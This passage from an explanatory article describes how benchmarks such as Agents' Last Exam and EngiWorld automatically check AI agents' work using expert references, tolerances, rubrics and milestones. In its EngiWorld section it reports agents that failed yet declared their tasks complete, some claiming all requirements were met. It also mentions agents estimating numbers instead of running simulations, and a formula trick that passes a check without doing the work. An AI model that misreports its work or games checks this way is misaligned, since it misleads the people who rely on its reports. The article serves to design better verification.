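# Checking the work products of AI agents automatically: expert references, milestones and rubrics

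## What agents hand in and what an automatic check needs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It reads a request, opens files, runs commands and clicks through programs, then hands in its work. This work, called the deliverable, can be one or more files, such as a spreadsheet, a video or a 3D model, or a changed state of some system. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Several recent benchmarks consist of professional work that takes a person hours to weeks. Each attempt by an agent, called a run, produces a deliverable that needs a score. Experts can grade every deliverable by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so benchmark builders try to write checks that software can apply on its own.

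The model only produces text, and separate software called the harness turns that text into actions. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two well-known harnesses. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark Agents' Last Exam at the University of California, Berkeley, describe a loop that mainstream harnesses share. The harness assembles the instructions and the history so far, sends them to the model, and treats the reply as either a tool request or the final delivery. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history, shortens the history if it has grown too long, and repeats the loop. The tools include shell commands, file edits and web searches. The researchers added 14 desktop actions for their benchmark, such as clicking, dragging, typing and taking a screenshot.

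The agent works in an environment, usually a virtual machine (a computer simulated on a server), that already holds the input files and the professional software. When the agent stops, a verifier evaluates its work. The verifier may be a script, a language model, or another agent that inspects the files.

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. Sun and colleagues found that with the harness fixed, the share of tasks earning full credit varied by 16.8 percentage points across models. With the model fixed, it varied across harnesses by 4.9 points for one model and 7.2 for another. The model therefore matters more, at least among well-built harnesses, but changing the harness can still reorder a leaderboard when scores are close.

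### One correct answer, many possible files

Suppose an agent has to value a company's shares in a workbook. Two competent analysts would order the sheets differently, label the rows differently, and round at different steps. They would also differ on whether to give the growth rate its own cell or put it inside a formula. Both workbooks could be right, but a byte-by-byte comparison of the files would fail one of them. The analysts should still agree on a set of values, so the verifier for an equity-research task in Agents' Last Exam checks the workbook against a manifest. For tabular work in general, such a manifest lists each field with its correct value and a tolerance, which is the largest accepted difference between the agent's value and the correct one.

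The same problem arises with machined parts, where the agent plans the cutter's movements in PowerMill, a program for computer-controlled machining. Many different sequences of movements produce the same part, so the verifier simulates the cutting rather than comparing the agent's instructions line by line with an expert's. It first checks for collisions and gouges, then compares the simulated surface with one from an expert.

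In video tasks, even acceptable finished products vary. One task supplies a clip of a bird in front of a green screen and a still image of the intended result. The agent has to remove the green, put the bird over a sky and match the still. Any two editors would treat the edges of the feathers a little differently, and changing the export settings alters pixel values across the whole frame. The verifier samples frames and measures how well the outlines overlap with those of the reference, both in the whole frame and in the region around the bird. This allows some variation, but not much. In a run that Sun and colleagues describe, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 exported a believable clip of a bird against a sky but scored zero, because the clip did not keep the relation between bird and background specified in the reference materials.

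In each case, someone had to decide in advance which properties of the deliverable the task fixes and which it leaves open, then find a way to extract the fixed properties from whatever file the agent submits. These two steps take most of the work in automatic checking. The methods of comparison differ considerably between numbers, shapes and images.

### Tests, criteria and preferences

Some tasks can be scored without human judgement once the right answer or the tests exist. In one cybersecurity task, the agent must recover a secret string from a program. The verifier tidies the submitted text, computes its SHA-256 hash (a digital fingerprint) and compares it with the hash of the right answer. Programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should. A test may still be badly designed, but it gives the same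 result every time.

Other work, such as a written report, has no such test, but a professional can still list the criteria that good work must meet. This list is called a rubric, and a human or machine reader decides whether the work meets each criterion. A rubric narrows the judgement but does not remove it. For a task on wrapping a texture around a 3D object, Agents' Last Exam asks whether visible seams and stretching are "absent enough" for the result to pass, so the reader still has to decide what "enough" means.

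For some work, an expert seems able to say only that one version is better than another. OpenAI's GDPval, which takes its tasks from economically important occupations, and the Remote Labor Index, which takes them from freelance projects, both rely on human experts for grading. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a variant called GDPval-AA, in which a panel of judges compares submissions in pairs on 220 tasks. The results are converted to Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players from their wins and losses, with one model fixed at 1600 as the reference point. Because the better of two bad reports still wins, these ratings rank the agents without showing whether any particular deliverable was fit for a client to use.

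An author can often move a task from one of these situations to another by changing what it asks for. Sun and colleagues give the example of a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, which they consider uncheckable. They replace it with a request to reproduce an existing game in RPGMaker XP, a game-building program. A script can then feed the same player inputs to the original and the copy, and compare the maps, the characters' attributes and the events. However, the new task no longer tests whether the agent can design a game. The benchmark's reviewers send a proposed task back for re-engineering or drop it if the only way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks right. A benchmark built this way will contain more reproduction, extraction and calculation, and less invention, than the professions it samples.

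### What "without human judges" means

People do a great deal of work on an automatically scored benchmark before the runs. For Agents' Last Exam, practitioners upload completed projects that took them days or weeks, along with the input files, the expected deliverable and a description of how to evaluate it. Reviewers accept each submission or return it for revision, as at an academic conference. Engineers then turn it into a runnable task with a scoring script and test it. Finally, a committee of experts checks whether the reference is correct, whether the agent gets enough context to reach it, and whether the tolerances are too tight or too loose. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the institute behind the benchmark, describes this as grading with no human judges, in which each task's expert author defines the reference output and the rubric.

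A committee that checks each task once has far less to read than a panel that grades each deliverable. Sun and colleagues' main comparison covers 16 pairings of harness and model on a public set of about 150 tasks, which produces about 2,400 deliverables even if every agent tries each task only once.

If the expert, judging in advance, makes a mistake in the reference or overlooks a legitimate alternative, the script repeats that error on every run, whereas a human grader looking at the actual work might notice it. The final review is therefore important, but 323 of the 1,490 task instances were still waiting for it when the paper came out.

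### What the verifier inspects and what it compares it with

Designing a check involves choosing what to inspect and what standard to judge it by, and these two choices are easy to confuse. The check can inspect the final deliverable or a milestone, which is an intermediate state or product that the verifier can check separately. The standard can be an expert reference or a rubric, and all four combinations exist. The confusion probably arises because milestones and rubrics both allow partial credit. But a rubric of ten criteria for a finished report gives partial credit without checking any intermediate step, and a milestone can have a single correct value that requires no rubric.

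| | Standard: expert reference | Standard: rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **Object: final deliverable** | The surface of a machined part, against the expert's surface | A written report, against a list of criteria |
| **Object: milestone** | The choice between two readers' markings on each X-ray, against the correct choice | Each of five successive work assignments, against its own criteria |

In the X-ray task from Agents' Last Exam, the agent receives nine chest images, each with two boxes that different human readers have drawn around a suspected area of collapsed lung. It has to pick the better box, log the decision and write a final impression. The verifier checks the impressions, whether the agent picked the right reader, and whether the box has an overlap of at least 0.50 with a hidden correct one (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). Claude Code with Opus 4.7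 handed in all three files in the proper format but scored 0.333. Its log showed that it reviewed only a few images in detail and used rules of thumb for the rest. The box choices are a milestone in the sense that they are an intermediate step in the work, but the agent hands them in at the end with the other files.

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) checks agents' work during the task. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments, or levels, within one professional role, and an agent must pass each level before starting the next. Another agent grades the work by using tools to extract evidence from the submitted files and the final state of the simulated applications, then comparing that evidence with human-written criteria. The whole benchmark has 16,125 of these criteria. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels but completed all five in only 23.3% of the tasks.

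In practice, designers mix the combinations within a task. Berkeley RDI writes that Agents' Last Exam judges an agent on the result and not on the method, which seems accurate for most of its tasks. But some tasks also check how the agent made the deliverable, because a plausible file is sometimes easy to produce without doing the work. In the bird video task, a vision model must confirm that the agent performed a keying edit and did not simply copy the source clip. A sound-synthesis task uses a screenshot as evidence that the agent worked on the project in audio software.

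### How Agents' Last Exam is built

Agents' Last Exam comprises 1,490 task instances in 55 subfields, grouped into 13 industry clusters. Its builders derived 51 of the subfields from the United States' official classification of occupations, excluding work not done mainly on a computer, and added four for newer kinds of digital work. By their mapping, 16 earlier benchmarks together miss 13 of the 55 subfields.

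An instance is one concrete set of inputs and expected outputs. Several instances can share a workflow and its scoring code. The machining workflow, for example, has 18 workpieces. There are therefore fewer than 1,490 distinct workflows, but the exact number is unclear. Sun and colleagues give 960 as the number of workflows in one place and as the number of instances submitted by outside contributors in another, and these two counts need not be equal.

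Each workflow is a program with three functions:

- `load()` returns the task description, its settings and the hardware it needs, without touching any machine.
- `start()` puts the virtual machine into a fixed starting state, copying in the files and launching the software.
- `evaluate()` collects what the agent left behind and returns a score between 0 and 1.

The virtual machine has four folders. The agent reads its materials from `input/`, finds the applications in `software/` and may write only to `output/`. The fourth folder, `reference/`, holds the expert's files. The agent cannot access it during the run, because it could otherwise copy them.

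Runs are limited to five hours, and 3.8% of them reached that limit. When a run ends, `evaluate()` scores whatever is in the output folder. An empty folder or a file of the wrong shape scores zero. Most of the scoring programs also return zero if a reference file is missing, which prevents a faulty installation from inflating a score but penalizes the agent for the fault.

For 88.5% of the openly released workflows, the scoring code runs on the host, the machine that controls the experiment, after the host has fetched the agent's files. Sun and colleagues prefer this because anyone can review the code and rerun it later on the saved files. The other 11.5% need software that cannot leave the virtual machine, such as licensed machining programs. For these, the host uploads a script that does the measuring inside the virtual machine, then reads a score from the text the script prints.

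### Results from June to November 2026

Two numbers summarise an agent's performance. The mean score averages the partial scores, and the full-pass rate is the share of tasks that receive full credit. In the paper of June 2026 the best configuration was Codex with the model GPT-5.5, at 24.0% full passes overall. Its results by tier of difficulty were these:

| Tier | Tasks | Full passes | Mean score (of 100) |
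|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2 |

(The tiers overlap, so they add up to more than the 152 public tasks the paper counts here; elsewhere it gives 150.) On the hardest tier, no configuration fully passed more than one of the 38 tasks (2.6%). The mean scores show that agents often completed part of the work, particularly on the easier tasks. The two measures can also rank agents differently. With the same model, the Berkeley team's own simplified harness, ALE-Claw, had a higher mean score than Codex on all three tiers but a slightly lower full-pass rate overall.

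Newer models have since scored considerably higher. In July, Berkeley RDI reported 30.6% full passes for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 152-task set. Claude Opus 5.5 is first at 38.2% on *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived 147-task leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that helps to fund and develop the benchmark. By late November 2026, Snorkel AI's current leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, covered 122 public tasks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 45.9% full passes and a mean score of 77.4.

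The tasks changed between the 24.0% and 45.9% scores, so the increase is not purely progress. Two agents appear on both of the later leaderboards with the same model and harness. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code went from 38.2% on the 147 tasks to 43.4% on the 122, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex went from 34.2% to 42.6%. These gains of five to eight points probably reflect the different selection of tasks, perhaps with some variation between runs. Most of the rise since June is still likely to be real progress.

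The public tasks are also only a sample of the full pool. Sun and colleagues ran one agent on the full pool and found that its pass rates by industry cluster closely tracked those on the June public subset (a correlation of 0.89), though the full pool was somewhat easier. The November subset has 19 tasks each in business, computing and medicine, but only one in the social sciences and two in law, which is far too few to measure how well an agent does legal work. Snorkel AI also publishes no breakdown by tier for the November subset, so the near-zero result on the hardest tasks dates from June and may well be out of date.

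## Comparing a deliverable with an expert reference

An expert reference is usually one of many acceptable outputs, so a verifier that compares a deliverable with it needs a rule for which differences count as errors.

Let A be the set of all acceptable outputs for a task and r the reference, which should be a member of A. The verifier extracts some properties f from the agent's output y and from the reference, measures the distance d between them, and accepts y if this distance is no larger than a tolerance t:

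$$d\big(f(y), f(r)\big) \le t$$

A perfect check would pass every sound output and no others. A false rejection occurs when the verifier fails sound work, and a false acceptance occurs when it passes unsound work. A wider tolerance lets more outputs pass, so it reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. A better choice of properties to compare can reduce both. For example, a designer can compare the values in the cells that the task names instead of the bytes of two workbooks.

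### Checking the reference and setting the tolerance

An error in the reference is worse than ordinary noise because the verifier then fails the agents that found the right answer. In Agents' Last Exam, some of the reference files and lists of permitted labels come from public papers, datasets and standards, and some come from the experts' own past projects. Sun and colleagues record these sources with the task so that the committee reviewing the references and tolerances can trace a doubtful value.

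To judge a tolerance, a reviewer needs to know how much good answers vary and how far likely mistakes fall from the reference. Suppose the reference for a simulated cooling time is 40.1 seconds, and two other competent engineers get 39.8 and 40.4. Good answers then differ from the reference by up to 0.75%. If an engineer who forgets to enter the coolant temperature gets 43.0 seconds, that result is off by 7.2%, and a tolerance of 2% separates it from the good answers. If the same mistake gave 40.3 seconds, no tolerance on this number would work, and the designer would have to check something else, such as the coolant temperature stored in the project file.

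Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe a test of the verifier in *EngiWorld*, a benchmark for professional engineering software. The reference solution and any valid alternatives must pass, and deliberately flawed submissions must fail. Task authors label the alternative and flawed submissions before running the verifier, and a second person reviews the labels without relying on the verifier's output. If there is a disagreement, they review the task's specification and rerun the affected checks.

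In the audit of these verifiers, all 96 randomly chosen reference solutions passed, though only after review and repair, so some presumably failed at first. The verifiers also accepted 80 solutions made with an alternative simulation program and five alternative designs for a lightweight part, and they rejected 42 defective submissions. However, half of the defective submissions were empty and the other half reported numbers without the supporting files, so almost any verifier would have rejected them. The audit is therefore better evidence that the verifiers accept alternative approaches than that they reject a slightly wrong part.

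Testing the verifier on the reference solution also cannot reveal that the reference is wrong. If an expert misread the drawing, a verifier built around the expert's numbers will still pass the expert's file. Only an independent solution, or a reviewer who reworks the problem, is likely to expose such an error.

### Short answers and tables

A short answer, such as the secret string in the cybersecurity task, must match the reference exactly after the verifier normalizes the text, which may mean stripping spaces or ignoring capitalization. If a mathematics task accepts both "0.5" and "1/2", the verifier has to convert one into the other. Comparing hashes also lets the builders publish the scoring code without including the answer in it.

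Tasks involving financial filings, calibrations and clinical data produce many values at once, so the reference is a manifest that lists each expected value and how closely the output must match it. For a company's annual report, it might require the financial year to match exactly, revenue to be correct to the nearest million, and the growth rate to be within 0.1 percentage points of the reference value. The verifier scores each field separately, so an agent can still earn credit for the correct fields when another is wrong.

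The mould-flow task in Agents' Last Exam shows how this works on a simulation. Manufacturers make many plastic parts by forcing molten plastic into a mould, and they simulate the process first because moulds are expensive. The agent receives a project in the simulation program Moldex3D, a file of process settings and an empty results template. The project contains the geometry of a four-cavity mould, already divided into small elements for the calculation. The agent must enter the settings, simulate the filling, packing, cooling and warping of the part, and write the resulting pressures, clamp force, times, volume and weight into the template.

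The verifier rejects a results file that is missing, malformed or entirely empty. It then compares each number x with the value r from a hidden run of the solver and accepts a difference of up to 1%:

$$|x - r| \le 0.01\,|r|$$

If the hidden injection pressure were 80.0 megapascals, for example, the verifier would accept anything from 79.2 to 80.8. This range is narrow, but the task fixes the geometry, the material and the settings, so anyone who runs the simulation correctly should get almost the same numbers. If agents had to divide up the geometry themselves, legitimate results could well differ by more than 1%, and the same tolerance would reject some of them.

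The narrow band also makes it hard to earn credit by guessing. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached the right setup screens and submitted a results file, but it had estimated some of the values instead of reading them from a completed simulation. It scored 0.476. With a tolerance of 20%, several of those estimates might have passed.

A relative tolerance becomes too strict when the correct value is near zero. If the correct warp at some point is 0.002 millimetres, a 1% tolerance allows an error of only 0.00002 millimetres, which is far stricter than anyone needs. If the correct value is exactly zero, only zero passes. For such fields, a designer has to state an absolute tolerance instead, such as 0.01 millimetres.

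### Regions in images

In the chest X-ray task, the verifier compares the reader's box that the agent chose with a hidden correct one, known as the gold box. Two boxes drawn by hand almost never have identical corners, so the verifier measures their overlap. The standard measure is the shared area divided by the total area, called intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap G)}{\text{area}(P \cup G)}$$

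Here P is the agent's box and G is the gold box. The value is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap.

In an invented example, the gold box runs from 100 to 200 pixels across and from 100 to 180 pixels down, so its area is 100 × 80 = 8,000 square pixels. Reader A's box runs from 120 to 210 across and from 110 to 190 down, so its area is 90 × 80 = 7,200. The boxes overlap from 120 to 200 across and from 110 to 180 down, an area of 80 × 70 = 5,600. Adding the areas of the two boxes counts the overlap twice, so the union is 8,000 + 7,200 − 5,600 = 9,600. The IoU is 5,600 / 9,600 ≈ 0.58, above the required 0.50.

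Reader B's box runs from 150 to 250 across and from 120 to 200 down, with an area of 8,000. Its overlap with the gold box is 50 × 60 = 3,000, and their union is 13,000. The IoU is 3,000 / 13,000 = 0.23, so this box fails.

A threshold of 0.50 allows sizeable errors. A box of exactly the right size can reach 0.50 even if it sits a third of its width too far to one side, and so can a box that contains the whole gold box and has twice its area. This seems reasonable for a finding with blurred edges, since the two readers in the task disagree about the edges themselves, but it would be far too loose for planning where to put a needle.

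In this task the overlap probably decides few cases, because the verifier also requires the agent to name the correct reader. An agent that names the right reader and copies that reader's box should easily reach the 0.50 threshold. The threshold mainly catches an agent that alters the coordinates or copies the wrong row. The agent's other two files, a log of decisions and a list of final impressions, must match the hidden versions exactly for each case. Exact matching is possible for these files only because the task supplies a fixed list of permitted labels. If radiologists wrote their impressions in their own words, two correct files would rarely match.

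### Video and sound

The green-screen task applies the same measure to the edges in a picture. A file in the hidden reference folder lists the frames to compare. The verifier checks that the bird from the source clip is still present after editing, then computes the IoU of the edges.

Comparing edges penalizes small shifts much more than comparing boxes does. If the software draws each outline one pixel wide and the agent places the bird two pixels too far to the right, the upright parts of the two outlines no longer overlap, although no viewer would notice the shift. A designer can reduce this penalty by thickening the lines before comparing them, which in effect sets a tolerance in pixels.

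Comparing only a sample of a video's frames saves computation but can miss brief defects. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. If the verifier compares every thirtieth frame, it will miss a three-frame green flicker nine times out of ten. An editor watching the clip would probably see the flicker at once.

A video also has to match its reference in length and timing. In one animation task, the agent gives a singing character a movable skeleton in Blender, a 3D program, and reproduces the body motion from a reference video. The names of the 19 bones must be exact because other software finds the bones by name, but the motion only has to be close. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 submitted a preview of about 4 seconds for a performance of about 13.6 seconds. It had also damped the movements to keep the character's surface from distorting, and it scored 0.43. Any single frame could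 have looked fine, so a comparison of still frames that ignored length and timing would have scored the preview too high.

Two recordings of the same melody differ in nearly every sample of the sound wave, so it makes more sense to compare the notes than the audio. The verifier for an orchestral transcription task pairs up the instrument tracks of the agent's score and the reference score, then moves each note to the nearest point on a time grid before comparing the notes. The comparison therefore ignores a delay of two hundredths of a second but still detects a delay of a whole beat.

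### Interactive systems and programs

No single picture or table can represent a computer game or a building simulation, because its state depends on what the user does. Sun and colleagues therefore compare simulations, such as the copied role-playing game, by replaying fixed inputs. As part of the comparison for the game, the verifier takes screenshots during the replay and uses a vision model to check whether the map layout and the player's status match the original.

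Such a replay works only if both systems are deterministic. If a game's fights depend on random numbers, the same inputs can lead to different states in two perfect copies, so the designer has to fix their sequence or leave the fights out. The replay also tests only the places it visits. If the script never opens the door in the eastern tower, the agent can leave the room behind it empty without lowering its score.

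A verifier can check a program in a similar way, by running it on inputs that the agent has not seen and comparing the results with stored answers or with those of a trusted program. One task in Agents' Last Exam checks a data pipeline this way, where the pipeline collects, converts and stores records. The agent can write the pipeline in any style because the verifier never reads the code.

The check then depends entirely on which inputs are held out. A pipeline that converts ordinary dates correctly may still fail on a missing date or on 29 February. If the held-out inputs contain only ordinary dates, the verifier gives full marks even to a pipeline with these faults.

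### Spreadsheets

For each formula cell in a spreadsheet, an Excel file can store both the formula and the last calculated result. A cell that shows 5,400 may contain a formula that sums the cells above it, or a number that somebody typed in. The two look identical on the screen, and comparing values doesn't distinguish them.

Even comparing values takes several steps. Many agents write workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library that can insert formulas but does not calculate them. *SheetAlign* (2026), a method for training spreadsheet agents, therefore opens each workbook in Microsoft Excel and recalculates it before scoring. It then checks the cells named in the task with a comparator from another project, Spreadsheet-RL. The comparator rounds numbers to two decimal places, converts dates to Excel's internal day count and times to hours and minutes, and treats empty text as a missing value.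 Every target cell must match the reference.

Rounding to two decimal places sets a fixed tolerance, which suits some cells better than others. Growth rates of 3.4% and 3.1%, stored as 0.034 and 0.031, both round to 0.03. The comparator would treat them as equal, although they differ by about a tenth of their value. The same rule rejects a total of several million that is off by one cent.

The comparator checks a formula's recalculated result, not the formula itself, so a typed total passes as easily as one calculated by a formula. This may be harmless in a one-off report, but it defeats the purpose of a financial model. *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks in finance, gives the example of an expense sheet with a rate of 2% typed directly into the formulas. If the rate changes to 3%, the user has to find and edit every formula that contains it.

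*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a more recent benchmark on building financial spreadsheets, counts a number typed into a formula or a calculation cell as an error, because nobody can trace it to the inputs or update it from them. Typed inputs such as a tax rate are acceptable if the workbook marks them as inputs. The rule needs another exception, found in the instructions for spreadsheet agents in *Skill Transfer* (2026), for requests that explicitly ask for final pasted values with no formulas.

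A verifier can read the cells to check for typed numbers, but an agent can pass this check without solving the problem by entering `=5400+0`, which counts as a formula. Requiring the agent's formula to match the expert's word for word would reject some correct formulas, because the same calculation can be written in many ways.

Changing the inputs is a better test. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* applies it to a task in which the agent must build a small spreadsheet program. The checker enters 5 in cell B1, then formulas that make C1 twice B1 and D1 one more than C1. C1 and D1 must show 10 and 11. When the checker changes B1 to 7, they must update automatically to 14 and 15.

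The same test works on a workbook. Suppose column B holds the units sold in each of three months, 120, 150 and 0 (the third month has not begun). Cell E1 holds a price of 20, and the task is to calculate total revenue. Five submissions all show 5,400. The verifier then changes the third month to 100 units and the price to 22, and recalculates. The correct total is now 370 × 22 = 8,140.

| Content of the total cell | Before the change | After the change |
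|---|---|---|
| `5400` | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| `=(B2+B3)*E1` | 5,400 | 5,940 |
| `=SUM(B2:B4)*20` | 5,400 | 7,400 |
| `=SUM(B2:B4)*E1` | 5,400 | 8,140 |
| `=B2*E1+B3*E1+B4*E1` | 5,400 | 8,140 |

The test catches the typed total, the formula that leaves out the third month and the formula with the typed price. A check that the cell contains a formula would have caught only the typed total. The last two rows contain different formulas, and both pass. If the expert's workbook had the shorter formula, a word-for-word comparison would have rejected the longer one, which is also valid.

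The method requires the verifier to know which cells hold the inputs, so the task has to fix their positions or give them names, which leaves the agent less freedom to lay out the workbook. The changed values should also include any cut-offs. *DUET* (2026), a method that develops a solving agent and a grading agent together, tells agents to place each cut-off between price or weight bands exactly where the task puts it. A verifier that only tries weights in the middle of a band will not detect that a parcel of exactly 10 kilograms has been placed in the wrong one.

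Some checks on totals do not need an expert's workbook. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a budget workbook that must assign expenses to the right payers and give consistent totals and after-tax revenue. The paper's automatic evaluator at first inspected only labels and headers, which would be present even if the numbers were wrong. An updated version read the expense and revenue cells, and a recalculation from those cells then tested the totals. This shows whether the workbook is internally consistent, but not whether the agent copied the right expenses into it.

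Even a perfect comparison of cells misses much of what people make in spreadsheets. *Back to the Future* (2026) presents 150 tasks in which agents create formulas, charts, pivot tables (summaries that the user can rearrange) and conditional formatting in realistic workbooks. In one example, the agent calculates each person's body mass index, highlights the high values and plots the index against age. A comparator that reads only the index column would pass this workbook even if the chart were missing. To check the chart, a verifier has to open the chart object and read which cells it plots.

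### Solid models and other engineering files

It is also easier to make an engineering file that looks right than one that works, and comparing it with the expert's file takes several measurements. Software measures the distance between two surfaces by spreading points over one and finding the nearest point on the other. The machining task in Agents' Last Exam uses 10,000 such points. Measuring from only one surface can miss errors. If an agent leaves a thin post off a bracket, nearly every point on the agent's surface is still close to the expert's surface, and the software can detect the missing post only by measuring from points on the expert's version of it.

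A part's volume is quick to compute and can show that the part is too thick, but it can't show that a hole is in the wrong place, because a misplaced hole removes just as much material. A verifier can therefore check whether chosen points lie in material or in a cavity. In one EngiWorld task, Gemini 3.7 Flash cut the channel from the wrong face of a lid for a microfluidic device, which guides tiny amounts of liquid. The check found material where there should have been a cavity, and vice versa.

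Topology describes how the parts of a shape connect, for instance whether a surface closes around a solid or has gaps. One Blender task asks for a wall of 100 separate bricks within one mesh, the network of flat faces that represents a surface. A single slab with a brick pattern might look the same in a picture, so the verifier counts the disconnected pieces.

A sculpted surface can be close to the expert reference and still fail because its mesh is broken. In a sculpting task, Gao and colleagues measured the root-mean-square height difference between the agent's surface and the target. Gemini 3.7 Flash had an error of 0.151 units and scored 0.804. Qwen3.8 Flash had a similar error of 0.181 but scored zero, because its mesh contained collapsed faces, overlapping triangles and places where the surface had more than one height. Software used later in production may be unable to use such a mesh.

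EngiWorld applies checks of this kind to six fields: mechanical design, physical simulation, machining, buildings, electronics and 3D content. Its 1,301 tasks use 26 programs. Experts prepare a reference solution for each task, which shows that the task is solvable and supplies the quantities from which they set the limits. The verifier passes any design that meets the requirements, rather than comparing the agent's file with the reference solution as a whole.

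After a run, the verifier reopens the submitted files inside the virtual machine, using either the engineering program's own interface or a parser for the file format. There are separate parsers for solid models, drawings and building models, and the verifier reads structural simulation results through the simulation program's database. If the agent exports a design to a common exchange format, the verifier re-imports the exported file, so an error in the export counts against the agent. This is sensible, because a colleague would receive the exported file.

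Gao and colleagues group the checks as follows:

| What the verifier reads | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Overall dimensions, volume, surface area and whether the solid is valid | Values within stated bounds and a correct topology |
| The profile of a cross-section at a chosen place | Deviations within a tolerance, for example between 0.005 and 0.08 mm depending on the task |
| Material, cavities and holes | The required pattern, with at most, for example, 0.1 mm³ of leftover material |
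| Materials, loads and other settings of a simulation | The required assignments and parameter values |
| Simulation results | Values within an absolute or relative error |
| Electrical connections, the roles of objects and references between files | Exact agreement |

The last row has no tolerance because each connection either matches the required one or doesn't. In one successful run, the agent connected a processor to a memory chip through eight data lines. If it had swapped two of them, the other six would still have been correct, but the schematic would have broken the one-to-one pin mapping that the task required. Only the file's meaning has to match exactly, so the verifier accepts different names or representations wherever the file format treats them as equivalent.

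An agent can fail a whole task by exceeding a small tolerance. GPT-5.6 Sol designed a mount for a thermal-camera target but left 3.70 mm³ of material in a screw hole, about the volume of a cube 1.5 millimetres wide. The limit was 0.1 mm³, so the run scored zero.

### EngiWorld's results

Gao and colleagues ran seven models on 306 of the tasks. Except on tasks that ask the agent to optimise a design, a run earns one point if it meets every criterion and zero otherwise. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average at 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.6. The other five scored between 16.7 and 26.3. All seven models scored zero on 129 tasks, and all seven solved 30.

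These averages do not estimate how the models would score on all 1,301 tasks. The researchers drew four or five tasks from most combinations of program, task type and interface, so rare combinations count for more than they do in the full benchmark. The list of models also leaves out Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best current score is probably higher.

Every model did better with typed commands than with a mouse and screenshots. The difference was modest for Claude Opus 5, which scored 48.6 with commands and 40.5 without them, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 48.3 to 2.0. Machining was the weakest field for every model, with no score above 12.5, although this result is based on only 16 tasks.

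When the stronger models failed, they usually declared the task complete and handed in files that did not pass. This happened in 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's. Some of the final reports stated that the work met all requirements. This is a good reason to measure the files themselves rather than accept an agent's description of them.

The optimisation tasks put the reference to a different use, as the far end of a scale. Let m be the quantity that the agent has to improve, such as the mass of a part. For designs that satisfy all the engineering constraints, many tasks compute the score as

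$$q = \frac{m - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{ref}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

and cut it off at 0 and 1. If the initial part weighs 500 grams and the expert's improved one 400 grams, an agent that reaches 430 grams scores 0.7. One that reaches 380 grams scores 1, the same as the expert.

Other optimisation tasks subtract a penalty from 1 without regard to the starting design, so an agent can score well even if it makes the design worse. On the sculpting task, for example, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.804, but the surface it started from would have scored 0.880. Of 231 optimisation runs, 169 scored zero, usually because the design broke a constraint, and only nine received full marks.

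### Valid work that arrives by another route

One rejected run shows that a wrong answer can be hard to tell from an unexpected one. The agent had to simulate a metal part under a pulling load. It entered the load as a negative pressure of 11.111 megapascals on a 30 by 3 millimetre end face, which equals about 1,000 newtons of tension (11.111 N/mm² × 90 mm²). The simulation finished and produced results, but the verifier rejected the run because the task required the agent to define the load as a force or a displacement.

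For a steady pull on a flat face, the two descriptions should give nearly the same stresses, so the rejection looks harsh as a judgement of the engineering. It is still correct on whether the agent followed the specification. The verifier could have accepted both descriptions by computing the total force from whichever one the agent used, and it should probably do this in tasks where only the stresses matter.

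In another run, the agent produced all 18 required files for a circuit board enclosure, but it did not give the column for the mounting hole diameter the heading that the task specified. The verifier could not find the diameter, so it stopped before examining the enclosure and gave a score of zero. Other software may well depend on that heading, but the score does not show whether the enclosure was any good.

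Ten of Gao and colleagues' engineering targets come in two versions, which makes it possible to see how much such requirements matter. The version with a prescribed route requires the agent to extract the board's measurements in KiCad, build the enclosure in OpenSCAD, assemble it in FreeCAD and render it in Blender, delivering 18 files along the way. The free version allows any software in any order and requires only a single file with the assembled 3D model. Seven models attempted both versions of four of these targets. All 28 runs with the prescribed route failed, while 13 of the 28 free runs succeeded.

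The researchers conclude that passing work between programs is the main obstacle, and the wider results support this: only 6 of 168 runs succeeded across all tasks that prescribe several programs. But four targets are a small sample, and some of the failures had little to do with engineering. On the camera mount, Gemini 3.7 Flash submitted a 478-byte log of its software use when the verifier required at least 500 bytes, so the run failed before the geometry was checked. In the free version, the same model built a valid assembly in 41 turns. An office that expects to revise the enclosure later has good reason to ask for the intermediate files, but the length of the log doesn't affect whether the board fits.

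## Milestones: checking the work before the end

Agents did far worse on EngiWorld's circuit board enclosures when the task prescribed a route and required intermediate files, but designers still have a good reason to check work before the end. If they check only the final deliverable of a task that takes hours, an agent that never started gets the same zero as one that made a single mistake in the last file. Many designers therefore score milestones, also called checkpoints, subtasks or stages. These can be required products, necessary states or prescribed steps. Checks on prescribed steps are the most likely to fail sound work.

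### Products, states and steps

Suppose a city's health department asks an agent to collect last year's readings from the city's air-quality sensors, build a model that forecasts pollution a day ahead, and write a report on how accurate the forecasts are.

One possible milestone is the cleaned table of readings. The department may want this table as well as the report, because its staff will use it again next year. In that case, the table is a required intermediate product, and a verifier can compare it with a reference like any other deliverable. If the request asked for the table, it is fair to deduct points from an agent that doesn't supply it.

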